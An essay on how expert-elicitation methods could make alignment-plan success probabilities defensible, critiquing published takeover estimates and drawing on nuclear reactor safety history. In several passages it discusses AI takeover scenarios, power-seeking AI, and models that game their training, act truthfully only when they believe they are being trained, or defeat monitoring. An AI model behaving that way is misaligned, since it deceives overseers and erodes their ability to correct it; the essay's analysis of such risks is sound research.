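# Eliciting defensible probabilities that an alignment plan will succeed

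## What would make an insider's success probability defensible?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. An alignment plan is a stated course of research and decisions meant to achieve this for advanced systems. People in the field often give a probability that a plan will succeed or fail, but these numbers are usually personal guesses with no record of how they were reached. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the 1970s, when they had to estimate the odds of reactor accidents too rare to count. They turned to expert elicitation, which obtains probabilities from experts through a documented procedure that outsiders can inspect. Volcanologists, public health researchers and others have since adopted it.

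### The numbers in circulation

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, publicly resigned over the danger of AI, and Hubinger backed him. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) and was not clearly on track to get one.

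Anthropic does have a stated plan for the early general-purpose systems that would come before superintelligence. As a post on its Alignment Science Blog describes it, developers audit a model at several points in training, using many methods in parallel. If they see signs of misalignment, they look quickly for the approximate cause, rewind training as far as needed, and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans.

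Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over people against their will, for each of several scenarios. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks plans by the political will they require. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years, and under Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months for safety work. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does this work with little computing power. Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt estimates the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

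Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists other estimates, with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20% for extinction, Elon Musk at up to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 25% for things going "really, really badly". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave no number but wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control.

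### What a reader cannot learn from them

It is hard to say what event each of these people has in mind. Hubinger's figure is about every human dying by roughly 2036. Greenblatt's is about takeover, which people might survive, and each of his percentages is conditional on the world following the plan in question. Hubinger's figure has no such condition, so it has to average over everything that companies and governments might do. Amodei's phrase doesn't make clear which outcomes count.

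The wording of a question can substantially change the probability people give. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave 5% to AI advances causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question named loss of control as the cause. The second event is part of the first, so it cannot be more probable. These are typical answers across a group, so no single respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, a reader's estimate of the risk would have differed by a factor of two depending on which result they saw.

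Estimates for plans with the same name may also refer to different events. In 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and his team at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published their own Plan A, a verified deal between the US and China that delays superintelligence until about 2040. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of "total catastrophe" even if governments adopt the plan. Greenblatt's estimate for his Plan A is a 7% chance of "takeover". The two may disagree about alignment, but they may also hardly disagree at all, since the plans differ in detail and "total catastrophe" could include wars or dictatorships that "takeover" leaves out. Kokotajlo's team also puts the chance that anything like their plan happens at 5% to 20%. That makes the chance that it happens *and* ends in catastrophe 0.75% to 3%, so an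 article that quotes 15% and another that quotes 3% could be reporting the same belief.

Subtracting the risk of takeover from 100% also doesn't give the probability that the plan will succeed. A world that follows Plan A might avoid takeover because the plan worked or because alignment was easy all along.

The evidence behind Hubinger's number is also unclear. GDN Online reports that he called the risk from existing models "low", worried about systems that might soon improve themselves, and did not specify how extinction would happen. Insiders work with models the public has not seen, so a number like his might rest on unpublished experiments. It might also rest on general argument or on what colleagues believe, and these three kinds of evidence deserve very different amounts of trust.

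Kokotajlo's team has run about a hundred tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. About ten of them began from something like Plan A. Those ten went better on average, though Kokotajlo recalls roughly two in which misaligned AIs took over after a new administration eased restraints on AI development. Two in ten is weak evidence for a figure near 15%, because the person playing the AIs often decided whether they were aligned, so the tally mostly reflects what the players already thought about alignment.

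Some insiders can show stronger forecasting records than others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, notes that Greenblatt placed second among 413 entries in a public contest to forecast AI progress in 2025. Kokotajlo came 41st and his co-author Thomas Larsen 16th, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Hubinger's post did not include a forecasting record.

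An insider's probability is also easier to defend if they say what would change it. Greenblatt does this better than most. His estimate of the risk rises more than tenfold from Plan A to Plan E, so readers learn that he thinks political will and time matter enormously. But the two figures don't show which research result would move him from 7% to 3%, or to 20%. "Greater than 10%" is even less precise, because 11% and 90% both satisfy it. Axios remarks that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented. A number used that way may not change with evidence at all.

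### Probabilities, ranges and test questions

All these figures are subjective probabilities, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers. If a researcher gives a model a 30% chance of passing next month's audit, the chance to win a prize if it passes should appeal to her as much as the chance to win the same prize by drawing a red ball from an urn with 30 red balls in 100. People can state such a probability for an event that has never happened because it doesn't have to be based on a count of past cases.

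Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% probability, about one in ten of them will happen. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, not of a single forecast.

For quantities, experts give a credible range, the interval they think contains the true value with a stated probability, usually 90%. If an expert's 90% range for next December's top score on a coding test is 50 to 85, she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the score will fall outside it. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, show how an analyst can check such ranges. Suppose an expert gives ten 90% ranges and three true values fall outside them. If each range really had a 90% chance of containing the true value, three or more misses would still occur by chance with probability 0.07. The probability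 is 0.01 for four or more misses and 0.002 for five or more. Their method uses this probability to calculate the expert's calibration score, not as a pass mark. Because an expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, the analyst also scores how narrow the ranges are.

The check needs questions with known answers, but the most important questions have none. Elicitation therefore uses two kinds of question. A target question is one people want answered but cannot yet check, such as "If governments carry out Plan A, will AI systems take over by 2050?" A seed question is one from the experts' field whose answer the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts do not. An example is "What share of the flaws planted in this test model will the auditors find?"

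The 2025 forecasting contest shows that some forecasts about AI can be checked against results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for the year's best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The actual best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a set of professional hacking tasks, the median forecast was 62% and the actual score was 82%. Forecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

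Some critics would say that no such apparatus can make a figure for extinction defensible. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that the public takes "10%" from an alignment lead as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a track record of predicting one. He is right that this track record doesn't exist. Whether a record on other questions could substitute for it depends on the type of question, and Colson and Cooke offer a way to classify questions. Experts are unnecessary where anyone can observe the quantity, such as the speed of light, and no help where a field has no relevant expertise or related measurements, as with the behaviour of a god. The ideal case for using experts is a question like a new chemical's toxicity to people, which an experiment could settle in principle but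 not in practice, and where data from other organisms may offer a starting point. Colson and Cooke also warn that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on how people behave.

An alignment plan can depend on both scientific questions and questions about behaviour. Whether an audit would catch a deceptive model is somewhat like a question about toxicity, because researchers can plant deception in small models much as toxicologists dose mice. It is uncertain how far the results carry over to far more capable systems, but that is at least a scientific question. Whether the US and China would keep an agreement for ten years is mostly a question about behaviour, and alignment researchers have no special claim to know the answer. Gold's objection applies much more strongly to questions about behaviour than to scientific ones.

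### Cooke's four requirements

In 1991, Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on nuclear risk, set out four conditions that expert judgment must meet to be treated as scientific data: accountability, neutrality, fairness and empirical control.

Accountability means that a competent outsider can trace how the questions led to the result and repeat the process. For an alignment estimate, that would require publishing the exact wording of the question, the version of the plan, the date, who the experts were, what each answered and why, and the rule for combining the answers. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first documented its elicitation and opened it to scientific review, which uncovered big differences between experts that an average alone would have hidden. This is harder for alignment because some of the best evidence is held by companies that consider it confidential. A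 reviewer with access could vouch for it, but everyone else would have to trust the reviewer.

Neutrality means that the method encourages experts to state what they believe. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, and a little algebra shows how it works. Let *p* be the probability an expert believes and *q* the one she states, and let her penalty be the squared distance between *q* and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Her expected penalty is

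*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

and this is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so honesty pays. Not every sensible-looking rule has this property. If the penalty is the plain distance instead of its square, the expected penalty becomes *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), and an expert who believes 10% does best by stating zero. No rule of either kind can reward honesty about human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect. For that target question neutrality has to come indirectly, from scored seed questions and from some protection against employers with a stake in the answer.

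Fairness means that the analyst does not prejudge the experts. In alignment, the choice of panel could determine the result by itself. Among the reactions to the 2026 Plan A that Mowshowitz collects, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that the plan would work as written, because he thinks humans who work on alignment with AIs are likely to converge on wrong answers. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario so implausible that he is not sure where to start. A panel that excluded both views would produce a tidier but less fair number. Weighting experts by rank would also prejudge them. Nolan quotes Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." That may well be informative, but treating it as evidence of danger assumes that senior people judge the danger better. A fair analyst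 would start with equal weights and adjust them only for performance on test questions.

Empirical control means checking experts' judgments against data that could prove them wrong. This is the hardest requirement for an alignment estimate to meet. The format of the 2025 contest comes close to meeting it, but the questions covered benchmark scores, OpenAI's own risk ratings, company revenue and public opinion, not whether an alignment technique would work. Greenblatt's second place is good evidence that he can forecast AI progress a year ahead, but much weaker evidence that his 7% estimate is sound.

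### Auditable and accurate

An outsider can audit an estimate that meets the demand for accountability, checking which question the experts answered, on what grounds, and whether the arithmetic is right. Such an estimate may still be badly wrong, since a panel could publish every answer it gathered and miss the truth by a factor of ten. Hubinger's bare ">10%", which nobody can audit, could still turn out to be sound.

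Colson and Cooke draw a related distinction between two meanings of validation. It could mean checking that the stated numbers reflect what the expert believes, but nobody can measure this, because elicitation is the only way to find out those beliefs. It could also mean checking that the beliefs reflect reality, which an analyst can do wherever data exist.

A question about whether an alignment plan will succeed yields at most one outcome to check forecasts against. Suppose the 7% and the 15% for Plan A did concern the same plan and the same event. If governments carried out the plan and no takeover followed, that outcome would favour the lower figure by 0.93 to 0.85, a ratio of about 1.09, which is almost no evidence. To tell the two figures apart with the confidence usual in science, an analyst would need the results of roughly a hundred comparable plans. Evidence that such a figure is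 accurate therefore has to come almost entirely from how the same experts did on other questions.

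## What event is the probability about, and does splitting it into steps help?

In 2026 Paul Christiano returned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, as its executive director. His post explaining the decision gives several probabilities and enough of his reasoning for an outsider to start checking them.

Nobody can yet work out from the arithmetic inside a large language model how often it will solve a given kind of mathematics problem. People have to run the model and count. ARC wants mechanistic explanations of how a network's computation produces its behaviour that are good enough to predict the behaviour without counting. Researchers could then predict how a model would act in situations unlike its training. For instance, they might learn that it gives truthful answers only when it classifies its situation as training, and change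 the training objective accordingly.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years reduces the risk of takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

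### A goal, a failure and a difference

The 10% is the probability that ARC, a research group, reaches a technical goal, which a reader could easily mistake for the probability that things go well. A 20% risk of takeover means an 80% chance of avoiding one, and most of that 80% has nothing to do with ARC. A takeover could also happen after ARC reached its goal, if companies ignored its methods.

The 20% to 30% is about the failure of methods that mostly other people are working on. Christiano notes that it is close to his overall probability of takeover, but he calls this a bit of a coincidence. The methods could hold up in principle while developers apply them badly. They could also break down, and someone could find a replacement in time. If *B* stands for breakdown and *T* for takeover, then

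P(*T*) = P(*B*) × P(*T* given *B*) + P(not *B*) × P(*T* given not *B*).

If P(*B*) is 0.25 and P(*T*) is 0.20, the risk of takeover could be 0.5 after a breakdown and 0.1 otherwise, or 0.65 after a breakdown and 0.05 otherwise. Breakdown accounts for about 63% of all takeover risk in the first case and 81% in the second. This share matters for ARC, which Christiano presents as a backup in case existing methods fail, but his published numbers don't determine it.

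Christiano's 20% and 19.6% are both probabilities of the final outcome, the first without ARC's work and the second with it. "A couple of percent" here means 2% of the original risk, or 0.4 percentage points. Someone who read it as two percentage points would think ARC five times as useful as Christiano does. He says that success would cut the risk by a lot and that working now makes success significantly more likely, but he gives neither amount. Leaving aside the smaller benefits he also counts, his figure would fit if success halved the risk and the current work added 4 percentage points to the chance of success, or equally if success removed 80% of the risk and the work added 2.5 points. A critic who thinks 19.6% is too optimistic would need to know which of these combinations to dispute.

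### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts have a test for whether a question is clear enough to assign a probability to. A question passes if a clairvoyant with access to every future newspaper and instrument reading could answer it without asking what the analyst meant. Ronald Howard, who set out the test in 1988, later specified that the clairvoyant knows all events and measurable quantities but has no judgment. Questions that rely on words like "good" or "significant" therefore fail, because someone would have to judge what counts as good or significant.

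In a footnote, Christiano defines ARC's most ambitious goals. ARC must be able to find explanations for the behaviour of trained models automatically and efficiently. The methods must also work for models trained on real-world data, and must keep learning about the environment separate from testing the model's computational machinery. The explanations must yield estimates of the quality ARC is aiming for. These should include answers to questions that nobody could feasibly settle by running the model many times, but that should be easy for anyone who understood how it worked.

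This is much better than an undefined "success". It excludes, for example, a method that works only on toy networks trained on artificial data. But a clairvoyant would still need to know whether a method counts as automatic if an engineer has to steer AI agents through it for a month, and what it should be more efficient than. ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra computing power than the best empirical method does. That could serve as a yardstick, but Christiano does not say that it is the standard for success. ARC also sets its own target for quality and could lower it as it learns what is possible. The deadline is vague too, since two people could disagree about whether the same AI systems were broadly superhuman.

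The event behind the breakdown figure is less clearly defined. Suppose an AI escapes its developer's control in 2029, after the developer skipped half of its planned audits. The clairvoyant could list everything that happened and still not know whether existing methods broke down or the developer failed to use them. The cut in takeover risk cannot pass the test, because it compares a world with ARC's work to one without it, and only one of those worlds will exist. An analyst can only ask for the probability of takeover under each condition and subtract.

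Christiano's example of the mathematics problems suggests a version of the technical goal that would pass. By the end of 2028, will anyone publish a program that predicts a language model's success rates on 20 kinds of mathematics problem, and does so more accurately than test runs using the same amount of computation on at least 15 of them? An analyst would also have to specify the model, the measure of error and who chooses the problems. The resulting question is clear but narrower than what Christiano meant. ARC might produce such a program and still be unable to recognise a deceptive model, or miss the date by six months and then succeed at everything. An analyst could ask for the probability of this narrow event, and then for the probability of the broader goal if the event happens and if it doesn't.

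An estimate also needs a date. In September 2026, Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the "meaningful risk" of losing control lay in the very near term, and that full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. By November, he was giving a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to an interview in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). ARC has to finish before broadly superhuman AI arrives, so if Christiano now expects such AI sooner, his 10% may be out of date even if his view of the research hasn't changed.

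Patel also reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This doesn't necessarily mean he has become far more pessimistic since his earlier estimate of a 20% to 30% chance of a breakdown. Several approaches with even odds might do better together, and methods that last until AI is broadly superhuman might still fail against something much stronger.

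### Auditing the 10%

According to Christiano, ARC's plan rests mainly on two bets. One, which he thinks is very likely to be right, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. His evidence comes from mathematics and physics. When people have been surprised by the behaviour of simulated billiard balls or the frequency of primes, they have eventually understood it in essentially every case.

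The other bet is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Training finds complicated behaviours by automatic search, and ARC hopes that a similar search could find the explanations. Christiano calls this bet much riskier and puts its probability below 50%.

If, for illustration, "very likely" means 0.9 and "less than 50-50" means 0.4, both bets succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Since Christiano's total is 0.10, the probability that everything else ARC needs goes right must be 0.10 / 0.36, or about 0.28. "Everything else" would include finishing in time, getting the methods to work on real-world data and having enough staff and computing power. Christiano never states this number, but his stated estimates imply something like it, so an interviewer could ask whether he believes it.

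The answer depends heavily on how one reads Christiano's words. If the bets have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.49, the remaining conditions have a probability of 0.21, so ARC would probably fail even if both of its central ideas were right. If the bets have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the remaining conditions have a probability of 0.63, and most of the doubt is about whether explanations are feasible to find. An early test of that idea would then be much more useful. Christiano thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which fits the second reading better.

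There is a further problem with the multiplication. Nobody can find an explanation that does not exist, so Christiano's "less than 50-50" may already include the possibility that some behaviours have no good explanation. Multiplying by 0.9 would then count the same doubt twice, and the remaining conditions would need a probability of 0.25 instead of 0.28. The difference is small here, but it grows with the number of steps. The correct rule for three steps is

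P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*),

so the expert has to judge each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have succeeded.

### Steps that stand or fall together

That is hard to do, because success at an early step should often change an expert's view of the whole subject. Suppose a plan has three steps and an expert gives each one 50%. Multiplying gives 12.5%. But suppose also that all three depend on one unknown fact, whether neural networks are orderly enough inside for people to understand. If they are, which has a 50% chance, each step works with probability 0.9, and if they are not, with probability 0.1. Each step still has an overall probability of 50%, but the chance that all three work is now

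0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365.

The expert who multiplied three separate guesses was too pessimistic by a factor of almost three.

Ignoring the same kind of dependence makes a set of safeguards look safer than it is. If five safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing, and fail independently, the chance that all five fail is about 3%. If one unknown fact instead makes the chance of failure either 90% for every safeguard or 10% for every safeguard, and the two cases are equally likely, the chance that all five fail is about 30%.

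Christiano's case for taking a breakdown seriously is similar. He thinks that attempts to shape what models learn could all fail together if very capable models game their training however developers set it up. Monitoring methods could all fail together once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Better detection would reveal the problem, but developers might still have no good response. The number of methods in use is therefore weak evidence about whether at least one of them will work.

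### Causes missing from the list

An analyst who splits an event into parts can also leave some out. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe their 1978 experiments on whether people notice such omissions. They used a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure to its possible causes. Nuclear engineers draw fault trees for reactor accidents, but the one in the experiments was for a car that won't start, delaying a trip by at least a minute.

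The psychologists showed the full tree to one group of 93 people, who were not recruited for any knowledge of cars. It had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus "all other problems". The group estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each heading. Two more groups saw trees with three of the branches missing. The psychologists warned all three groups in the instructions that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities.

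People who fully allowed for the missing branches would have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The psychologists calculated that share from the answers of people who saw the full tree. They then repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "All other" with full allowance | "All other" as answered |
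|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students moved about 16%. Slovic and colleagues' conclusion that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as everyone else therefore seems slightly harsh, although the difference could be chance, since only 16 mechanics saw the incomplete tree and 13 saw the full one. Still, even the mechanics overlooked more than half of what was missing.

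In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of any kind to be less likely. An expert who considers only five of the ten ways an alignment plan could fail may likewise be too confident in the plan. An incomplete list of ways to succeed would instead make the expert underconfident. For example, ARC might reach its goals even if explanations are hard to find in general, because the ones it needs happen to be easier, but multiplying the probabilities of its two bets leaves out that possibility.

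Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for the error. Missing causes may not come to mind, which psychologists call availability. People may be unsure which heading a cause belongs under, so one person might file a loose cable under the battery and another under the starting system. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Analysts can guard against all three with little extra work. They can ask experts to list failures themselves before seeing the analyst's list, define each heading, and tell the experts who drew up the list and how.

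### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) also multiplied the probabilities of steps to produce a widely discussed estimate of the chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is roughly an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

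| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
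| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new numbers for the premises. Small changes would have been enough, since raising the two premises at 65% to 75%, the one at 80% to 92%, and the two at 40% to 46% gives 10.4%. Readers could see where the original 5% came from, but they can't tell whether Carlsmith later changed his mind about one premise or a little about all of them.

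The usual objection to such estimates is that an analyst can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by adding steps, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, calls this the multiple stage fallacy. Six steps at 80% each give 26%. If the analyst splits each step in two and still gives each one 80%, the answer falls to 7%, even though nothing about the world has changed.

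Carlsmith acknowledges this bias and also warns that people may fail to imagine updating on the earlier premises. But he replies that using few premises can also mislead, because someone who forecasts the conclusion directly may overlook how many things have to happen for it to come true, and some events do require many conditions. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reworded it in terms of things going well, which gave about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

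The reply is a fair defence of splitting, but the check is weak because Carlsmith tried to make his numbers consistent across the versions and, as he admits, had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A stronger check would be to randomly assign experts to different versions and compare their answers.

Carlsmith also accepts that his product is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. For example, developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, an adjustment he calls especially unprincipled. One or two points could easily be too few, given how little the mechanics allowed for missing branches.

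The fallacy can bias the estimated probability that an alignment plan will succeed in either direction. Splitting success into many steps makes success look unlikely, and splitting failure into many steps makes failure look unlikely. An analyst could therefore get the answer they wanted by choosing which one to split. One protection is to split both and check whether the two probabilities add up to 100%.

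### When the factors are uncertain too

Carlsmith was also unsure about his individual premises. When he put in low and high values for them, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about.

Such uncertainty can pull the median of a product well below its mean, as in this example using the illustrative numbers for ARC. Suppose an expert gives 0.4 to the bet that explanations are feasible to find, but thinks that after another year of research she would be equally likely to say 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7. For the remaining conditions, she would be equally likely to say 0.04, 0.20 or 0.60, which average 0.28. She is sure of her 0.9 for the bet that explanations exist. If the two uncertain factors vary independently, there are nine equally likely products, from 0.4%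 to 38%. Their mean is still 10%, but their median is 5.4%. Six of the nine are below 10%, largely because one low factor is enough to make a product low.

Her probability that ARC will reach its goals is the mean, because that is the chance at which she should be willing to bet today. The median describes where her opinion is likely to end up after more research. An analyst who collected her ranges and reported the median as the chance of success would understate her probability by almost half.

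The mean also depends on how the two factors are related, so she would need to specify that before anyone could multiply them. If their low values always occur together, as do their middle values and their high values, the mean rises to 15%. If the low value of each always occurs with the high value of the other, it falls to 5%.

Her ranges are also likely to be too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people set bounds they think have a 98% chance of containing the true value, 20% to 50% of the true values fall outside. Experts can also do badly. A 1976 study asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges contained it. If the expert on ARC widened her ranges but kept the same averages, the median would usually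 fall further below the mean.

### When to split

*On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* is an empirical study of when conclusions assembled from judgments about parts of a question beat direct judgments. It warns that splitting questions dogmatically, at the expense of simplicity, can produce worse inferences than unaided judgment.

A step is most worth separating when it has its own evidence or its own experts. Researchers can test on small networks how the difficulty of finding explanations grows with network size. People who forecast AI progress know something about how long ARC has before its work becomes obsolete, and ARC's researchers may have no special insight into that. By contrast, splitting the bet that explanations exist into five smaller philosophical bets would make the expert guess five numbers instead of one.

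To check the product, the analyst can also ask for the overall probability before showing the expert any steps, then ask about each step. If Christiano said 10% directly but his steps multiplied to 3%, for example, he might have forgotten a route to success, counted one doubt twice, or never thought hard about the 10%. He could then revise whichever number he trusted less, and the analyst would publish the original answers alongside the revision.

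## What did nuclear safety learn from putting numbers on reactor accidents?

Nuclear engineers were multiplying the probabilities of steps towards a disaster decades before Carlsmith did so for AI. In the 1960s they used fault trees mainly to compare designs. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* explains that any overall probability could be far off, because engineers had little data and could easily miss some kinds of accident. Some officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted an overall probability anyway. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), they hoped to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters.

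The AEC started a study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. It took about 60 people three years. By then the NRC had taken over regulating reactors, and it published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400.

### How WASH-1400 arrived at its numbers

Rasmussen's team had to calculate how often a meltdown would happen, because no commercial reactor of the kind they were studying had ever had one. They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. To find the chance that each system would fail, the team used fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes.

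A made-up example shows how the diagrams fit together. Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the core melts if emergency cooling then fails. Emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough. Each pump fails one time in 100, so if they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. But the pumps share a power supply, which fails one time in 1,000. Emergency cooling therefore fails about 11 times in 10,000, and the chance of a meltdown by this route is about one in 900,000 per reactor per year. The shared power supply accounts for about 90% of that chance.

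The team did this for thousands of possible accidents at two reactors. They used data on how often pumps, valves and pipes fail and operators and maintenance workers make mistakes. Where data were missing, engineers estimated probabilities from experience. The team then combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather and population records, making 140,000 combinations, to estimate how many people would die.

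The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a chance of one in 200 each year for the 100 reactors expected by 1980. Most core melts would kill nobody. The estimated chance that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people was one in a million per year, which the executive summary compared to the chance of a meteorite killing as many. The study gave the uncertainty in these probabilities as a factor of five either way.

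The meteorite comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. A separate table showed that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year could also cause 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades.

### What the Lewis review found

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC set up a review under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty and that its factor of five was too small, though they could not say what the factor should have been.

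One calculation shows why. The team estimated the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about one time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, all three fail one time in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all the rods, all three fail one time in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures and got one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, 500 times as high. The team had no good reason to prefer either method, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

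The reviewers preferred to rely on operating experience. Operators in Germany had once found a reactor's emergency shutdown system out of action during a test. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years, and after allowing for how often a reactor needs the system, the reviewers put the chance that it would fail when needed at about 6 in 100,000. This was four to five times the estimate in WASH-1400. The error in WASH-1400 was serious, but much smaller than the 500-fold difference between the two averages might suggest.

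Other errors made the estimated risk too high. Rasmussen's team did not account for people's ability to improvise, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a fire in 1975. They also smoothed some results by adding 10% of the probability of neighbouring categories of accident, which raised the estimate for no good reason. The reviewers could not work out how far the errors cancelled, but industry analysts argued in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the probabilities were too low by a factor of four at most, and were most likely too high.

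Understating uncertainty can also make the risk itself look smaller. Some readers had mistaken WASH-1400's medians for means. Suppose one in 20,000 is the median of a distribution that is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, and the factor of five either way gives its 90% range. The mean is then about one in 12,000. If the range should have been a factor of 20 either way, the mean would be about one in 3,800, with the same median.

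Lewis and colleagues did not object to subjective probabilities as such. They noted that betting odds at racetracks are subjective and match the results remarkably well over time. Rasmussen's team had asked engineers only about individual steps in an accident, and nobody had given a personal probability for a meltdown as a whole. Most of the numbers in circulation for AI are personal probabilities for the whole outcome. Lewis and colleagues were most worried about steps that nobody had any experience of, such as the steel vessel that holds the core bursting.

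They also found the report so hard to follow that outsiders could not properly check it. The executive summary, the only part most policymakers read, described the rest poorly and understated the uncertainty. Lewis later agreed with a television interviewer that the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were (*Nuclear Reactors*, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report).

The Commission responded in January 1979 that it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable (NRC, 1979). It did not withdraw the method, but according to an NRC account of its policy statement, it withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate.

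### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Pumps that supplied water to its steam generators stopped, a relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling.

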